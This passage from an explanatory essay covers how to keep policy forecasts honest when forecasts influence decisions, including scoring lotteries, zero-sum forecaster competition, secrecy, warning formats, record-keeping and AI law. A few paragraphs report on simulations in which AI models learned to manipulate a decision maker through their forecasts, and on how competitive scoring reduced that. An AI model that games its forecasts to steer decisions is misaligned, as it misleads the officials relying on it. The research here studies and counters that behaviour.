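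Suppose the ministry chooses the policy with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other policy 5% of the time. It multiplies the forecaster's score by about 1.05 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The forecaster's expected score is the sum of the expected Brier scores for both policies, whichever one the ministry prefers. An honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. A forecaster who claims 95% for policy A can expect about 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, which is worse.

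The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes follow advice it believes is bad. In 100 countries it would choose policy B about five times, which would cause two more collapses than always choosing A. That is far fewer than the 40 extra collapses the lie would cause, but a minister would struggle to explain to parliament that a lottery had chosen the policy with a 90% risk. If forecasters doubt that the minister would follow the lottery's result, they lose their incentive to be honest.

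A smaller chance of taking the worse option does less harm but makes the scores much noisier. If the ministry takes the worse option once in 1,000 decisions, it has to multiply the score from that decision by 1,000, and it may wait decades to get it. This is easier for a company training an AI model in a simulation. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used such scores in simulated markets where learning programs each held part of the information needed for a decision.

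Chen and colleagues also say a ministry can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert only for a recommendation and paying according to the result. An adviser who earns a bonus if the state survives will recommend policy A, because it offers a 50% chance of the bonus instead of 10%. But the ministry learns only which policy is better, not how dangerous the situation is. The bonus also has to reflect everything the ministry cares about. A bonus for survival alone could reward an adviser for recommending a violent crackdown.

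### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. A forecaster's result is its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, so the results always add up to zero. If a policy makes events easier to predict, every forecaster's score improves equally, so a forecaster can win only by being more accurate than the others.

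In Hudson's main version, the ministry believes the more favourable forecast for each policy. Suppose two forecasters both claim that the risk under policy A is 95%, so the ministry chooses B and they score equally. If one of them reports the true 50% instead, the ministry chooses A and the honest forecaster beats the other by about 0.20, so each has a reason to abandon the lie. A forecaster who claimed that B's risk was only 10% would get the ministry to choose B, but would then lose to an honest rival by 0.64.

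Hudson proved that the ministry gets its preferred policy and an honest forecast for it without choosing at random. He also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can do this. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the same incentive by accident. Forecasts for policies the ministry rejects may still be somewhat inaccurate. A small amount of random choice can fix that, and the ministry can limit it to policies it would be willing to follow.

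The ministry also has to describe its options in detail. "Send mediators" doesn't specify whom to send or when, so forecasters could still influence those choices. The ministry could choose among 1,000 detailed plans in about ten rounds, without comparing every pair, by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half to keep.

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true risks, which is never the case in politics. Suppose one of two forecasters honestly but wrongly believes that the risk of collapse under policy B is 40%, while the other correctly reports 90%. Both report 50% for policy A. A ministry that believes the more favourable forecast will choose B. The mistaken forecaster will get a bad score, but the state will probably have collapsed. Averaging the two forecasts gives 65% for B and would have led the ministry to choose A. Hudson shows that averaging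 also preserves honesty when there are two forecasters, provided the ministry's preferences are consistent in a standard sense. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

The experiments are encouraging but very simple. In Hudson's simulation with eight actions, models trained to compete became more accurate and did not learn to manipulate the decision maker. In a second experiment, competition reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The best results came from comparing two slightly different predictions by the same model, which worked faster than removing the reward for manipulation. Results were similar with other scoring rules and more forecasters, so they are less likely to depend on one design choice. Nobody appears to have tested the method on real political questions.

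Making forecasters compete for scores also can't remove outside motives, such as an owner's bet on a default. A forecast that assumes a particular decision by the ministry can still frighten lenders who read it.

### Who should read the forecast?

Whether secrecy reduces the danger depends on how both lenders and officials would react to a warning. Suppose lenders would withdraw if the warning were published, adding ten percentage points to the risk of collapse. Whether or not it were published, the ministry's mediators would lower the risk by eight points, but its loans department would cancel a loan, raising the risk by six. Publishing the warning would then raise the risk by eight points in total. Keeping it secret would lower the risk by two, but only if nobody leaked it and the loans department didn't react more strongly to a secret warning than to a published one.

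| Who receives the forecast | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Outsiders can check it, and aid groups can prepare | Runs by lenders, or flight by residents |
| Officials of one government | Markets and armed groups don't see it | Nobody outside can judge its quality |
| Allied governments | They can coordinate sanctions, aid or evacuations | More leaks, and many governments making the same mistake |
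| The threatened government | It can reform, or renegotiate its debts early | It may arrest its opponents |

Sweijs and Teer favour closed systems but concede that secrecy only partly prevents leaders from misusing warnings. They quote a modeller who wondered whether Nigeria's president might read the modeller's coup forecast and prevent the coup. They also argue that the mere claim that a warning had led to killings would make people trust outside help less, even if a suspicious autocrat would have crushed dissent without the warning.

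Regional bodies have less freedom to keep warnings from the governments they monitor. CEWARN, the warning system of an East African regional organisation, has monitors living among local people, and its parent organisation represents the governments of the countries it watches. These ties give it access and local knowledge that a European ministry lacks, but they also give those governments an interest in the content of its warnings. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, avoids the problem by forecasting droughts and floods instead of conflict, which Sweijs and Teer say would be too sensitive for an impartial agency to forecast.

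The European Union uses a restricted system. The European Commission's *EU conflict Early Warning System* (2021) sets out a procedure in which senior managers choose priority countries using a statistical index, intelligence and diplomats' reports, then discuss the results with member states. In *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, Bressan (2024) praises the system for combining these sources but notes that outsiders can hardly assess the quality of the intelligence. She wants the European Parliament to ensure that officials compare how well each source predicts events.

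A government could let outsiders check some of its forecasts by publishing them after their deadlines. Lenders would then have little to react to, and researchers could see what officials had known. Forecasts that reveal an informant, for example, would still be too sensitive to publish. It also makes sense to share different forecasts with different parts of a threatened government. A finance ministry can use a warning about debt to start talks with creditors, while a map of likely protests is mainly useful to the police.

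### What a warning should say

An official who reads "60% risk of collapse" can't tell whether the 60% already includes help from the ministry. A more useful forecast would be: "45–70% within twelve months if the ministry keeps its present loans and sends no mediators; 30–55% if it sends mediators in March. Both assume that the forecast stays secret." The ranges show how unsure the analysts are, and because they overlap, the official can see that mediation may achieve nothing.

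Many analysts prefer words to numbers. Bressan reports that some think the only threshold that matters is 51%, or "more likely than not". That is a poor rule for rare disasters. Mueller and Rauh's thresholds for intervening were about 5% and 20%. An official who heard only "unlikely" could not tell a 5% risk from a 20% risk. Numbers also make it possible to check analysts' accuracy afterwards. Bressan adds that without a common format, decisions may depend on which expert is most persuasive.

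Readers also need to know how the producers adjusted the forecast. According to Bressan, the developers of the EU's model tuned it to give false alarms rather than underestimate risks. That may be sensible for choosing countries to study, but a bank or finance ministry shouldn't read the results as calibrated probabilities. Managers choose ten priorities from 20 candidates, partly by considering the EU's interests and influence, so the final list is not a ranking of danger. A country could be missing because the EU has little chance of helping it.

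Forecasters and officials should also separate what they expect to happen from what they hope a forecast will achieve. Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views, taken from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. One treats a forecast's influence as an opportunity to do good, and the other tries to correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first can damage a model's credibility and the second can lose benefits. A ministry can reduce this conflict by having analysts make the forecast and someone else decide whether to release it, so that readers can trust that nobody raised the estimated risk to get their attention.

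### Keeping records

A ministry can't learn much from its forecasts unless it knows what people did with them. For each forecast, it should record:

- the number, its range, its assumptions and the version of the model;
- who read it, and when;
- what each reader thought the risk was beforehand;
- what they decided, and what they had planned to do otherwise;
- whether it leaked.

The reader's estimate before seeing the forecast is easy to collect and especially useful. A 60% forecast probably changed little if an official already thought the risk was 60%, but it probably mattered if the official had thought the risk was 10% and sent mediators the next day. These records cannot show whether the mediators prevented a war. Showing that requires a comparison, such as a randomised trial.

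The EU already records part of this. Under the 2021 procedure, EU diplomats wrote a report one year after the first visit to a priority country, covering the country's risks and the EU's actions. A second visit followed about six months later, and after two years the ambassadors reported on whether the actions had helped. This is more follow-up than most warning systems appear to have. But the ambassadors were partly judging their own work, and the European Commission asked them to assess the effect on the conflict only "where feasible".

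Governments should assess the accuracy of forecasts separately from their usefulness. Sweijs and Teer suggest keeping a tally of diplomats' forecasts and giving more weight to diplomats who forecast well. If the tally includes forecasts that triggered a response, it could reward diplomats who keep their forecasts just below the threshold for action. A fairer tally would score each diplomat's conditional forecast for the policy the ministry followed. It would also need joint scoring or some random choice, or diplomats could gain by steering the ministry towards predictable policies. The people who responded to the warning should be assessed separately on what they achieved.

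Detailed records are politically risky because they show who ignored a warning. An official who fears an inquiry may ask for a spoken briefing instead of a written one, or warn about every country. Sweijs and Teer list fear of political liability among the things that can distort a warning system. An independent auditor who keeps the records closed for a few years could reduce that fear, though a parliament may not want to wait to see them.

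### Which laws apply?

Most AI laws barely cover forecasts of coups or wars, partly because they exempt national security and partly because they focus on decisions about individuals. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a foreign ministry also uses such a system to plan development aid, the exemption does not cover that use. But the Act's strictest duties, including automatic logging, apply to listed high-risk uses, which do not include forecasts about whole countries.

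The Act does ban AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban could affect a police force that turned a forecast of unrest into a list of suspects, unless it was acting for national security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

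In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Its memorandum excluded national security systems, which a separate directive covers. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoking some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum also updated the agencies' governance and oversight policies.

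NSPM-11 requires companies to get approval before altering AI models that the military is using, according to Jackson Chen (2026) in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. This provision could help agencies evaluate forecasts. If a company replaced a forecasting model without telling officials, they might go on trusting its forecasts because of the old model's record, which would be weak evidence of the new model's accuracy. Under the approval rule, an agency could test the new version first, though the rule could also delay repairs to a model that has started to make bad forecasts.
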